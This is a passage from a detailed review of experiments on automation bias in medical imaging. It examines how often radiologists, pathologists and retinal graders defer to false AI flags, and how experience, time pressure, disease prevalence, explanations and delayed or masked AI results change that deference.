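The radiologists rated each artery from 1 (certainly no aneurysm) to 4 (certainly an aneurysm). Without the AI, the three inexperienced radiologists gave the lowest rating in 19 of 30 readings (63.3%) of the falsely marked arteries. When they could see the marks, they did so in 7 of 30 (23.3%). The count for moderately experienced radiologists fell from 18 to 14, a change that could be due to chance. The count for very experienced radiologists stayed at 19 of 30.

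Most of the ratings that rose had started at 1, so the marks swayed readers who had been certain when they read alone. This is some evidence against the idea that anchoring matters only near the threshold, although most ratings started at 1 anyway and those had more room to rise.

The radiologists also said whether they would order a follow-up examination, the closest measure here to a referral. Inexperienced radiologists would have followed up 10 of the 30 false findings when reading alone and 22 when they saw the marks. The number they cleared therefore fell from 20 to 8, which gives a deference rate of 60% by the formula a = 1 − c/h. The rate was about 5% for the moderately experienced radiologists and slightly below zero for the very experienced ones. For all nine together it was 19%, although the pooled change in recommendations was not statistically significant.

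Specificity reflected little of this. Per-patient specificity was 79% with and without the AI. It fell from 81% to 66% among the inexperienced radiologists, which was again not significant with so few scans, and rose in the other two groups. The calculation also counted "likely not present" as a correct clearance even when the radiologist asked for another scan. Two participants said they would feel compelled to follow up a marked finding for legal reasons, even if they doubted it. A radiologist who did so could send a healthy person for tests without lowering the specificity score.

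The inexperienced radiologists could benefit from trusting the program, since they found 69% of the aneurysms alone and all of them with the program.

This design most resembles the work of a secondary grader reviewing scans that an AI has flagged, because every scan carried a mark and the radiologists had to decide which marks were correct. The staffing differs, because a screening programme would not normally ask someone with less than a year's experience to clear its false positives alone.

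### Readers who cleared more false flags with the AI

Experienced screening readers gave almost the opposite result. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) had ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammography cases while cameras tracked their eyes. Six weeks later, the same readers read the cases again with a commercial AI product. The AI's errors were real, but the researchers had chosen cases to include many of them. The set held 14 healthy women the AI had flagged, 14 cancers it had missed, 26 cancers it had flagged correctly and only 6 healthy women it had not flagged.

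The readers' median sensitivity for the missed cancers fell from 71% to 39%. Their median specificity for the falsely flagged women rose from 21% to 39%, so the median reader cleared five or six of the 14 instead of three. The deference rate in the formula is negative.

With the AI's help, the typical reader recalled about six in ten of the healthy women the AI had wrongly flagged. Without the AI's help, the typical reader recalled almost eight in ten of them, which mainly shows how difficult these images were. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, describes the readers as "maintaining good specificity" under false flags. This is too generous, because they only improved on a very poor starting point.

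A wrong flag may help readers clear a healthy woman because of how the AI's results are displayed. The product marked any region that scored at least 10 out of 100 for suspicion. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reproduces a normal mammogram with three marks, two scoring 35 and one scoring 10. Six of the ten readers had picked out something to recall when they read it without the AI, but only two did so with the marks in view. A reader who was worried about a shadow may find a score of 35 reassuring. Readers may also have dropped suspicions about areas the AI did not mark. The study did not test either explanation, and neither would apply to retinal software that labels a whole set of photographs "disease" without giving a score or location.

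The readers may instead have become less willing to recall anyone. They all read first without the AI and then with it, and a general reluctance to recall would raise specificity and lower sensitivity, both of which happened on the AI's errors.

### The 2004 experiment

The same pattern appeared in one of the first experiments of this kind. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography*, studied computer-aided detection (CAD), older software that marked suspicious areas of a mammogram. A British trial of one such product had found no significant effect on readers' average sensitivity or specificity. Alberdi's group, who came from reliability engineering, wanted to know how likely a reader is to fail when the software has failed, which those averages could not show. The trial contained only about 16 cancers that the software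 had missed, too few for an estimate.

So the researchers built a new set of 60 cases with 30 cancers. The software had missed 20 of the cancers, placing no mark on nine cases and marking only the wrong place on 11. The researchers kept the set as similar as possible to the trial's sets so that readers would not notice how much worse the software was performing. Twenty readers from the trial read the cases with the software's output. Their sensitivity was only 52%, which made the researchers suspect that the cancers were just hard to see, so they recruited 19 other readers to judge the same cases without the software.

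| Cases | Correct decisions without the software | Correct decisions with it |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers, correctly marked | 90% | 81% |
| Cancers, marked in the wrong place | 66% | 53% |
| Cancers, unmarked | 46% | 21% |
| Healthy, falsely marked | 87% | 92% |
| Healthy, unmarked | 88% | 94% |

The suspicion was partly right, since senior readers later judged six of the cancers to be practically invisible. But even excluding those six, readers who had the software recalled only 33% of the unmarked cancers, compared with 54% for readers without it.

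False marks did no visible harm to healthy women. Results on the falsely marked cases favoured the software, 92% against 87%, but the difference was not statistically significant. The group with the software recalled fewer people in every row of the table, including cancers that the software had marked correctly. That looks more like a stricter threshold for recall than skill at spotting false marks. It could also reflect a difference between the two groups of readers, whom the researchers had not assigned at random.

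### Why silence can persuade more than a flag

Alberdi and colleagues suggested a reason for the lopsided result. Their software placed about two marks on the average case, so readers had learned that a mark meant little. The absence of marks was rarer and more informative. Some readers may have searched unmarked films less carefully. Others may have seen the cancer but decided against a recall because the software had not marked it.

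Bayes' rule supports this reasoning. If an AI has 95% sensitivity and 40% specificity, a flag multiplies the odds of disease by only about 1.6, while the absence of a flag divides them by 8. A sensible reader would therefore give little weight to a flag and much more to its absence. At 95% specificity the two are equally strong evidence, each changing the odds by a factor of 19. Readers who resist false flags from a noisy system are thus responding sensibly, but they may not resist them as well when the system is accurate enough for its flags to be strong evidence.

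The eye-tracking data are consistent with a mild loss of attention. On cancers that the AI had missed, Taib and colleagues recorded 0.44 fixations (moments when the gaze rests on one spot) per second with the AI, against 0.47 without it. On cases that the AI had falsely flagged, the average fixation shortened from 0.56 to 0.54 seconds. These changes are tiny compared with the changes in the readers' decisions, so most of the AI's effect probably occurred after the readers had looked at the images.

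According to AuntMinnie, Taib's team concluded that manufacturers should set their thresholds to avoid missed cancers, because people can dismiss false flags. Macdonald and colleagues describe the same assumption in retinal screening, but a clearance rate of 39% on difficult cases is weak support for it. More marks also lengthened readings, from a median of 25 seconds with none to 34 seconds with four or more.

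False positives and false negatives matter differently when the AI grades first. A breast reader who sees every image regularly sees ones the AI did not flag. An English secondary grader working after a retinal AI would see only a tenth of the images it called negative, so its false negatives would have little chance to influence that grader, and most of its errors in the queue would be false positives.

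### How far experience protects

The following rates show how often readers deferred to false flags in the studies where aided and unaided readings of healthy cases can be compared. For the brain scans, "cleared" means the radiologist recommended no follow-up.

| Readers | Cleared without the AI | Cleared under a false flag | Deference rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, inexperienced | 67% | 27% | 60% |
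| Kim and colleagues, moderately experienced | 63% | 60% | 5% |
| Kim and colleagues, very experienced | 63% | 70% | Below zero |
| Alberdi and colleagues, screening readers | 87% | 92% | Below zero |
| Taib and colleagues, screening readers | 21% | 39% | Below zero |

In these figures, mainly beginners deferred strongly to false flags. Each experience group in the brain study had only three members, so one unusual person could have greatly changed a group's figures, but other work points in the same direction. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, gave 20 radiology residents 15 invented breast cases. Each case had one version with a sound AI estimate of cancer risk and another with a false estimate, and each resident saw only one version of each case. The wrongly advised cases were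 therefore no harder in themselves than the others.

Early-stage residents chose the right management for a benign case 76% of the time when the estimate was accurate, but only 48% of the time when it was falsely high. Advanced residents chose correctly 92% of the time in both conditions. For a malignant case, a falsely low estimate reduced the early-stage residents' rate of correct choices from 92% to 48%, while the advanced residents again did no worse. However, the cases were written descriptions, so beginners had no image to check the estimate against and few grounds for disagreeing with it.

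Dratsch's very experienced radiologists are the exception, as they chose the correct category less than half the time when the AI's advice was wrong. This may be partly because choosing the exact BI-RADS category is a finer judgement than deciding whether to recall, and advice can easily shift it by one step without changing what happens to the woman. But a 2026 experiment with manipulated cases also found some deference among senior radiologists. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that the high-experience group still made biased decisions in about one in six of those cases, even after the researchers added explanations of the AI's output.

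Even skilled readers can miss an abnormality that the AI fails to flag. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) cites an analysis by Povyakalo and colleagues in which CAD raised sensitivity by 1.6 percentage points for the least discriminating readers and lowered it by 14.5 points for the six most discriminating.

Confidence probably explains some of the protection that experience gives. Diagnostic Imaging reports that Dratsch's inexperienced radiologists rated the AI's accuracy at a median of nine out of ten and their own skill at two. Anyone who believes those ratings has good reason to follow the AI. These radiologists averaged almost three years in the profession but only five months with mammograms, according to AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* (2023), so the relevant experience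 for a screening programme is with the particular task.

### What the test conditions do to the result

Every one of these experiments is artificial, and the artificial parts don't all push the same way.

Building up readers' trust before showing them errors probably exaggerates their deference to the AI. Dratsch's radiologists saw ten correct suggestions in a row before the first error could occur, and Kim's saw five hand-picked successes. Graders who work behind a noisy AI would learn in their first week that it is often wrong. In the London data of Rudnicka and colleagues, between 53% and 83% of flags, depending on the system, were for people without referable disease. In Taib's experiment, only 14 of the 40 flagged cases (35%) were false. Although these experiments contain far too many AI errors overall, a flag in Taib's was more trustworthy than it would be in a retinal clinic, so readers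 had less reason to discount it.

A high overall error rate has the opposite effect if readers notice it and stop trusting the tool. But they may not notice. Of the ten readers who returned Alberdi's questionnaire, four thought the software had missed the same proportion of cancers as in the earlier trial, when it had missed about twice the proportion. Five found its marks more useful than in the earlier trial.

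Experiments with simulated AI tools may understate or overstate how much readers defer to a real AI. An invented flag can land on a plainly normal image, where a careful reader should reject it easily, and this would understate deference to a real AI on confusing images. Researchers can also make an invented error look unusually convincing, which would overstate deference. In the companion experiment to Dratsch's, a senior radiologist drew the heatmaps by hand around the most plausible area.

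Including many cancers in a test set changes how people read it, even without AI. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists reading such a set without AI had markedly lower specificity than the original screening readers. Low unaided specificity hides deference to AI, because a reader who clears only three of 14 healthy women has only three correct decisions that a false flag could reverse, far fewer than a reader in ordinary screening who would have cleared most of them. Taib's result is therefore a weak test of whether false flags lower specificity in ordinary screening.

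Chance also affects these results. In the British CAD trial, readers who saw a case once with the software and once without it changed their recall decision about 28% of the time, and some of those changes were ordinary inconsistency. With only three people in a group, or 14 cases of one type, inconsistency alone can produce what looks like a substantial shift. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI in diagnosis, concludes that the evidence of harm from relying on AI comes from single or limited studies and does not establish how large or lasting the effects are.

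Researchers find smaller effects when they don't load the case set with AI errors. Hall (2025) describes an eye-tracking study in which 12 radiologists read 150 screening mammograms with and without an AI product, and neither sensitivity nor specificity differed. This result is somewhat reassuring about the average effect of a good product, but it is less informative about the falsely flagged women, because an average over all cases can hide a change in a small group. Alberdi's experiment was designed to address this problem.

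Of the study conditions, the absence of real patients is the one whose direction of bias is hardest to determine. Readers could not harm a woman by agreeing with the AI, so some may have taken less care and deferred to it more than they would at work. They also could not be sued for overruling a correct flag, which may have made them defer less. Kim's participants said that fear of a lawsuit would make them follow up findings they did not believe in. One added that referring doctors become uneasy when they learn of an AI finding, so the radiologist has to justify disagreeing with it. In a clinic that records the AI's flag beside the grader's decision, those pressures could make false flags harder to dismiss than they were in any of these tests.

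## Experiments on time pressure, disease prevalence and explanations

Time pressure, disease prevalence and AI explanations are easier to study in a laboratory than fear of a lawsuit. A grader with a long queue has less time for each image. An AI that sends apparently healthy people home changes how common disease is among the people left in the queue. The software may also highlight the parts of an image behind its result, which could help a grader reject a mistaken flag or make the flag more convincing.

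### Estimating tumour cells against the clock

Rosbach and colleagues tested time pressure on 28 pathology experts, just over half of whom had more than 15 years' experience. Each expert looked at 20 images of stained tissue and estimated the percentage of tumour cells, a figure laboratories need before running some genetic tests. At least two weeks later they estimated the same images again, this time with an AI's estimate on the screen. In both rounds, half the images came with a ten-second countdown.

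The AI was a working program that was accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest. It still reduced the experts' average error, from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with the countdown.

To count clear mistakes, the researchers treated an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25% tumour cells, the minimum for one kind of DNA sequencing. In 38 of the 560 AI-assisted estimates (7%), an expert who had been right without the AI followed it to the wrong side. In another 29, an expert who had been wrong without the AI moved to the right side after seeing its result.

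The 7% is a share of all consultations, including those in which the AI was right or the expert was already wrong, so it is not the deference rate used in the earlier formula. The share must be higher among cases where the expert was initially right and the AI was wrong. But some of the 38 reversals may be ordinary inconsistency, since nobody estimated the images twice without the AI. The count also combines estimates that were too high with ones that were too low, so it cannot be converted into specificity.

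To catch smaller shifts, the researchers also measured the weight of advice, or how far each expert moved towards the AI's estimate. That ratio is undefined when the expert's first estimate equals the AI's, and it can fall below zero or rise above one. They therefore also fitted a single equation to all the estimates:

final estimate = constant + b × own first estimate + w × AI's estimate

The weight on the AI, w, was 0.44, and the weight on the expert's own first estimate, b, was 0.55. The value of w was 0.48 with the countdown and 0.41 without it. Experts with longer careers relied less on the AI, as in most of the experiments with planted errors.

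These weights probably overstate the AI's influence. An expert who badly misjudged an image the first time would tend to be closer to the truth on a second attempt, even without help. A reasonably good AI's estimate is also close to the truth, so this improvement looks like movement towards the AI. The countdown made first estimates less reliable, which could raise w in the same way.

Experts gave the AI's advice a weight of 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than they had been, and still gave it a weight of 0.30 when it was further away.

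Reversals were equally common with and without the countdown, at 19 of 280 estimates in each condition. But the timed reversals missed the true value by 27.8 percentage points on average, compared with 19.4 for the untimed ones. Errors can grow without becoming more frequent because a reversal counts the same however far the estimate lands past the 25% threshold. Suppose 15% of the cells are tumour cells, the expert's first estimate is 18% and the AI's is 60%. An unhurried expert who moves 41% of the way to the AI's estimate ends up at about 35%, and a hurried one who moves 48% of the way ends up at about 38%.

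The heavier weight adds only three points in this example, while the gap in the experiment was eight points. Hurried experts also made larger errors when working alone. With 19 widely scattered cases on each side, the gap could be due to chance.

Referral is a threshold decision too, so this experiment gives little reason to expect many more needless referrals from hurried graders. However, a countdown doesn't reproduce clinical pressure well, because that pressure usually comes from the number of cases waiting. Research in other fields is divided. Rosbach and colleagues cite one study in which hurried people relied more on automation and another in which they relied on it less. A noisy AI would also create some of the pressure, since it would send graders many more healthy people to clear.

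### A reading list that is half cancers

Graders also respond to how much disease they have been seeing. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand used mammograms of 758 women from a Swedish screening programme. Half were diagnosed with breast cancer within two years and half stayed healthy, whereas nearly everyone in ordinary screening is healthy.

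Three breast radiologists followed the usual Swedish procedure. Two of them read each case separately, and if either flagged it, two of the three discussed it and decided whether to recall the woman. They read all the cases without AI and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI's scores and marks. The radiologists were not told what proportion of the cases were cancers, although two of them co-wrote the paper.

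| Who decided | Healthy women called positive (of 379) | Women with cancer called positive (of 379) |
|---|---|---|
| Original screening radiologists | 6 | 232 |
| Study radiologists without AI | 124 | 307 |
| Study radiologists with AI | 53 | 284 |
| AI alone | 15 | 261 |

The rise from 6 to 124 false positives happened before the radiologists saw any AI results. Specificity fell from 98% to 67%, while sensitivity rose from 61% to 81%. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the radiologists gradually realised how common cancer was in the set and began to recall women on weaker signs. That is plausible, but the study also differed from the original screening in other ways. Different radiologists made the original decisions, and they knew about earlier biopsies and reported symptoms. The study radiologists had only the images, and their recalls had no consequences for real women. Prevalence therefore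 accounts for an unknown share of the 118 extra false positives.

The AI's effect is the fall from 124 to 53. This comparison is less confounded because the same radiologists read the same images, although the reading with AI always came second. Specificity rose to 86%. With the AI, the radiologists also missed 39 cancers they had found without it and found 16 they had missed without it, a net loss of 23.

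In this experiment, relying on the AI raised specificity. At its chosen threshold, the AI was as specific as an average radiologist in ordinary screening, so it wrongly flagged few healthy women. The radiologists' false-positive count moved about two-thirds of the way towards the AI's, and their cancer count moved half of the way. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues describe this as a nudge towards the AI's operating point, which they distinguish from following the AI into every kind of error. If the nudge works in both directions, an AI with low specificity would push radiologists towards recalling more healthy women, but the experiment did not test one.

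When the radiologists changed their minds, they nearly always went from positive to negative. Counting each radiologist's readings separately, they dropped 168 flags in the second round and added six, only one of which was for a healthy woman. Of the 168, 161 were for findings they had placed in the lowest category of suspicion. They almost never dropped a finding they had rated as clearly suspicious, which fits the idea that an AI's result matters most near the threshold.

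Finding a single new false alarm is only mildly reassuring, because the AI wrongly flagged just 15 healthy women, and the radiologists may have flagged some of them without its help.

### How a filter changes the queue

When an AI is used as a filter in everyday screening, the grader's reading list is enriched with disease. In the earlier made-up example of 1,000 people, one person in ten has referable disease. Among the 275 people the AI flagged, 95 have it, or more than one in three, because nearly everyone the AI didn't flag was healthy.

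The increase in prevalence depends on the AI's specificity, as the wide range among the London systems showed. An AI with low specificity leaves most healthy people in the queue, so the proportion of diseased people rises only a little. Prevalence therefore influences graders most when they work behind a highly specific AI, where few healthy people remain to be harmed. Simple deference to the AI does the most damage when the AI's specificity is low.

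Secondary graders in England already see a higher share of disease than primary graders do, because primary graders filter out most people without retinopathy. If an AI replaced the primary grader and passed on more healthy people, secondary graders would see a smaller share of disease than they do now, which might make them slightly less inclined to refer. Primary graders currently see everyone, so an AI filter placed before them would raise the share of disease they see and might make them slightly more inclined to refer.

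When disease is common, it can be reasonable for graders to refer people on weaker signs, since a faint patch is more likely to be disease in a queue where a third of the people have it. In a queue of flagged images, however, disease is common because of the flagging. A grader who has already adjusted to the queue and then gives further weight to the word "disease" on the screen mistakenly counts the flag twice.

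### Heatmaps on healthy eyes

An explanation of the AI's result might help a grader judge whether a flag deserves any weight. Sayres, Taly and colleagues (2019), in *Using a Deep Learning Algorithm and Integrated Gradients Explanation to Assist Grading*, tested this with ten ophthalmologists and 1,796 retinal images from people with diabetes. The ophthalmologists graded images without help, with a bar chart of the AI's predicted grades, or with the bar chart and a heatmap. The heatmap coloured the areas that had contributed most to the AI's prediction. These are the results for moderate or worse retinopathy:

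| Help from the AI | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.4% | 96.6% |
| Predicted grades | 87.5% | 96.1% |
| Predicted grades and heatmap | 88.7% | 95.5% |

Nearly all the gain in sensitivity came from the grades. Sayres and colleagues saw no corresponding drop in specificity, which fell little compared with the gain in sensitivity. But the false-positive rate rose by about a third, from 3.4% without help to 4.5% with grades and heatmaps, although the confidence intervals overlap slightly.

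Heatmaps also made readers less accurate on eyes without retinopathy. Accuracy here meant choosing the exact grade, so calling a healthy eye "mild" counted as an error even though mild disease would not normally lead to a referral. One possible reason is that a heatmap can draw attention to a spot on a normal eye, where the reader may then find a speck that resembles a tiny bulge in a vessel.

Heatmaps were more useful on difficult images. An earlier abstract of the study, *Using a deep learning algorithm and integrated gradient explanation to assist grading*, reports that they helped graders when the AI's result was uncertain, when the photograph was poor, and when the eye had signs of advanced disease that are easy to miss, such as laser scars.

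The bar chart was more informative than a single label. *Improving the Effectiveness of Diabetic Retinopathy Models* (Sayres and Krause, 2018) describes an eye with moderate retinopathy that the AI scored highest for "no retinopathy" and lower for "moderate". Two of three ophthalmologists missed the disease without help. All three who saw the scores graded it correctly, though a label alone would have shown them the wrong grade.

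### Later studies of retinal images

Newer evidence weakens the case that visual explanations make graders less accurate on healthy eyes. Djoumessi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy*, built a network that adds up evidence from small patches of the image, so its marks show the regions that produced the result, whereas an ordinary heatmap is reconstructed afterwards. Six ophthalmologists, three of them authors, decided whether each of 60 images showed any retinopathy. They did this without the AI, with its answer and confidence, and with its answer, confidence and boxes around suspicious regions.

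On healthy eyes, graders were right 56.7% of the time alone, 84.2% with the AI's answer and 81.7% with the boxes added. The drop from 84.2% to 81.7% could easily be chance. The boxes cut the average decision time from 15.9 to 11.7 seconds.

The large improvement on healthy eyes is less relevant to an AI-first pathway than it appears. Readers working alone may have called so many healthy eyes diseased because two-thirds of the images showed retinopathy and they were told to count even mild signs. The AI had also correctly cleared 15 of the 20 healthy eyes in each set, and the significant gains came on images it had classified correctly. In an AI-first pathway, graders would see only five of those 20 healthy eyes, the ones the AI had failed to clear.

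Djoumessi and colleagues detected neither harm nor benefit on images the AI got wrong. But six readers and five falsely flagged eyes gave only 30 readings in each condition, too few to rule out that readers deferred to the AI at a substantial rate.

A larger glaucoma experiment, *Influence of artificial intelligence on ophthalmologists' judgments in glaucoma*, also found little sign of harm on average. Forty-five ophthalmologists judged 120 retinal photographs, first alone and later with an AI set up to be wrong 30% of the time. They were right on 47.9% of the images with wrong advice, close to their 48.4% on all the images when working alone. The comparison is loose because the images with wrong advice may have been easier or harder than the rest.

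Djoumessi and colleagues also asked two clinicians to examine 30 images in which the network had wrongly detected retinopathy with high confidence. The boxes usually contained real abnormalities, such as small vessel bulges or deposits, but these were too few or too slight for a diagnosis. Even accurate marks like these can mislead a grader deciding whether there is enough disease to refer.

In routine screening, some graders often reject an AI's proposal to refer a patient, even when it highlights suspected lesions. Since July 2020, four general practitioners in a screening programme in Navarre, Spain, have seen an AI's proposal before grading the photographs. If the AI proposes referral for retinopathy, it also circles the suspected lesions. Pinto, Olazarán and colleagues (2025), in *Improving diabetic retinopathy screening using artificial intelligence*, report that each doctor followed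 at least 94.6% of the proposals not to refer, but between 23.4% and 86.6% of the proposals to refer. The doctor who followed the fewest proposals to refer, at 23.4%, screened almost half of the patients.

The doctors' agreement with the AI more than doubled between 2019 and 2023, which suggests that the AI influenced them, though there was no control group. In 2020 and 2021, a rise in unreadable photographs pushed the AI's proposed referrals to about 35% of patients, but the doctors' own referral rate did not rise. This gives some support to the idea that graders discount frequent flags, at least when poor photographs cause them.

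An ophthalmologist who had not seen the earlier decisions reviewed 328 cases in which a doctor had rejected the AI's referral and recorded mild disease, and judged 306 of them (93%) referable. Pinto and colleagues had deliberately chosen difficult cases, so this rate does not apply to rejected referrals in general. Still, the review shows that a high rate of overruling can result from missing disease as well as from correctly identifying healthy people.

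The Navarre system highlights lesions only when it proposes referral, partly because earlier work recommended reserving heatmaps for positive results. This prevents misleading marks on the images of healthy people whom the AI clears, but not on the images of those it wrongly flags.

### Whether explanations expose wrong answers

Research across medical imaging gives little reason to rely on explanations to stop clinicians from accepting wrong AI results. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Trust rose in 24 of the 33 studies that measured it directly. Only six studies tested whether explanations reduce the acceptance of wrong results. Two found an improvement, two found harm, one had mixed results and one found no effect. In one of the studies that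 found harm, clinicians accepted 86% of the deliberately wrong AI answers. Both studies that found an improvement used systems designed to counter over-reliance, one of which presented contrasting explanations.

Heatmaps have had similar results outside medicine. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a review of 68 user studies, found that they most often made no difference to performance and led people to assume the AI was right even when it was wrong or uncertain.

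The content of an explanation may matter more than its presence. In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), a large experiment on clinical decision support, explanations helped or harmed people depending on whether the quality of the explanation matched the quality of the AI's answer. When the AI is wrong, a poor explanation can warn the user, but a convincing one hides the error. The boxes in Djoumessi's false positives are worrying because they mark real but minor abnormalities, so the user sees sound evidence alongside a wrong conclusion.

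The form of an explanation can also change its effect on the same task. In *Explainable AI Enhances Glaucoma Referrals, Yet the Human-AI Team Still Falls Short* (2024), optometrists deciding on referrals overtreated fewer patients when they had explanations based on scores, while explanations that ranked the importance of each feature may have encouraged over-reliance. A retinal system might likewise show the number of blot haemorrhages it has found alongside the threshold of eight for R2, so that the grader can check the count against the photograph.

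## Experiments on hiding or delaying the AI's result

Even a good explanation leaves the AI's answer on the screen. A programme could instead keep the answer off the screen, either permanently or until the grader has made a decision. Writers use words such as "blinding" for several measures that work differently:

- Masking the result: the grader never sees what the AI concluded about the person.
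- Masking the source: the grader sees an earlier result but doesn't know whether it came from an AI or a person.
- Delaying the result: the grader records a judgement, then sees the AI's result and may revise.

Hiding the AI's result from graders removes the anchor. If graders see the result but don't know it came from an AI, the anchor remains, and only the influence of their opinion of machines is removed. If the result is delayed, graders form a view before seeing it but can still move towards it afterwards.

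The radiology term "second reader" adds to the confusion because it has two meanings. *The Future of Breast Cancer Diagnosis in Japan with AI and Ultrasonography* uses it for AI whose result is delayed, as it is in many approved products. In breast screening, it usually means a person.

Hiding whether advice came from an AI or a human probably has little effect. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts* describes an experiment in which physicians received X-ray advice labelled as coming from either an AI or a human. The label barely changed how they rated the quality of the advice. Radiologists were slightly more confident in their diagnosis when the label said "AI", by 0.32 points on a seven-point scale. These ratings don't measure decisions, though. In one reader study of a whole pathway, the researchers randomised whether readers learned who or what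 had read first.

### Answering before the AI does

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested the effect of delaying the AI's result on 19 veterinary radiologists. Each looked at X-rays of 40 dogs and marked which of 33 findings were present. Eleven saw the AI's confidence in each finding straight away, with a red triangle beside any finding that scored at least 60%. The other eight answered everything first, then clicked a button to reveal the scores and triangles, and could change their answers. The correct answer was the majority view of 10 to 13 experts, and the researchers favoured images on which those experts had disagreed.

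Radiologists who saw the AI's result immediately marked 71% of the flagged findings as present, compared with 65% for those who answered first. The red triangle used to flag findings seems to have had its own influence. The immediate group marked 20% of findings that scored just below the threshold and 48% of those just above it, a jump of 28 percentage points. The group that answered first marked 25% and 40%, a jump of 15 points. Because the 15-point jump mostly reflects answers given before the triangles appeared, part of the 28-point jump must come from real differences between the findings.

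The next table covers only the findings on which experts usually agree, where the "correct" answer is most reliable.

| Radiologists' final answers | AI shown at once | Provisional answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI when it was right | 96% | 94% |
| Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | 38% | 34% |
| Marked an absent finding that the AI had flagged | 41% | 36% |
| Marked an absent finding that the AI had not flagged | 4% | 6% |
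| Missed a real finding that the AI had flagged | 11% | 8% |

Radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's advice agreed less often with both correct and incorrect advice. The row on wrongly flagged findings covers the task closest to a secondary grader's work. Radiologists cleared 64% of those findings when they answered first and 59% when they saw the AI's advice from the start, which corresponds to a deference rate of about 8%. The standard errors are three to four percentage points, so the difference could easily be chance.

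The benefit of seeing correct advice at once came from findings that the AI had rightly left unflagged, which were by far the most common. Across all 33 findings, the false-positive rate was 8% when the AI's result was shown at once and 9% when it was delayed, so the delay did not improve overall specificity in this experiment. It might help more when an AI filters the cases first and the grader rarely sees an unflagged one.

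The radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's result hardly used it. They changed 70 of their 10,560 answers, or about 5% of those on which they had disagreed with the AI. The experiment therefore came close to comparing reading with an AI to reading without one. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that people find it a burden to reopen a task they have just finished. The delay added no measurable time, as both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image. Those who answered first found the AI useful on 17% of images, against 36% for the others.

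People do sometimes revise an earlier judgement after seeing the AI's result. In *Clinician Assessment of Laryngeal Disease with Auditory AI before Laryngoscopy* (2026), clinicians assessed voice recordings for disease of the larynx, first alone and later with an AI. Their first answer differed from the AI's in 429 assessments, and in 151 of these (35%) their later answer matched it. When the AI was wrong, clinicians went from right to wrong in 28 of 264 assessments (10.6%) and from wrong to right in five. When it was right, they went from wrong to right in 94 of 536 (17.5%) and from right to wrong in 15.

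Some of those changes may have nothing to do with the AI. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026), an analysis of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays, points out that researchers who introduce AI at a second review of the same cases measure the effects of the AI and the second look together. The same is true of any study that delays the AI's result, unless a comparison group also reviews the cases twice without the AI.

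Direct comparisons between showing the AI's result immediately and showing it after a first read are still scarce, according to *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (Huang, Ling and colleagues, 2026). *Software using artificial intelligence for nodule and cancer detection in CT lung* (Geppert, Asgharzadeh and colleagues, 2024), a systematic review of AI in lung screening, found one. Sensitivity was 79% with immediate AI and 80% with delayed AI, and specificity was 81% and 82%, respectively. The six radiologists always read with immediate AI last, so practice could have hidden a difference.

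Outside imaging, Everett, Bunning and Chen report in *From tool to teammate* that diagnostic accuracy was 85% when the AI gave its opinion before the clinician, 82% when it gave its opinion afterwards, and 75% with ordinary resources. Timing seems to matter little for average accuracy. Neither comparison isolates the AI's false positives, the cases in which a delay would need to improve accuracy to be useful.

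### Masked and unmasked colleagues

Far more data is available on people who read after another person. In English breast screening, two readers examine every mammogram, and the software can hide the first reader's decision from the second by replacing it with the word "Entered". Only some centres use this option. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) compared the results for 1,119,191 women at 43 centres, all of which sent disagreements to arbitration.

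| Outcome | Second reader masked | Second reader not masked |
|---|---|---|
| Second reader rejected the first reader's recall | 38.6% | 33.0% |
| Women recalled after arbitration | 3.96% | 4.16% |
| Specificity | 96.89% | 96.68% |
| Sensitivity | 82.4% | 82.6% |
| Recalled women found to have cancer | 22.1% | 20.6% |

If masked readers judge as independent readers would, unmasked readers accepted about 15% of the recalls they would otherwise have rejected. That figure includes both women with cancer and healthy women.

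Unmasked readers copied recalls but not clearances. When the first reader had not recalled a woman attending her first screening, the second reader recalled about 2.3% of such women whether masked or not. Alberdi's readers did the opposite, which makes sense if people respond to whatever is rare. Recalls by a colleague are rare, at about one woman in 20, whereas marks from Alberdi's software were common. An AI that flags half of the people screened is more like that software than like a colleague, so graders may copy its flags less readily than these readers copied each other's recalls.

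The difference in specificity, 0.21 percentage points, is about 2,100 of every million healthy women. Copying could plausibly cause most of it. First readers recalled 5.35% of women at unmasked readings, so 5.6 points of extra agreement would send about 0.3% of all women to recall without arbitration. If arbitrators would have cleared 56% of these women, which was the specificity of third readers in Victoria, copying would add about 0.17 points to the recall rate, compared with an observed gap of 0.20.

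However, first readers, who had no earlier reading to copy, also recalled fewer women when the second reader was masked (5.09% against 5.35%). This may be because centres that mask have more experienced readers or different populations. The lower recall rate also appeared within the six centres that used both arrangements, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

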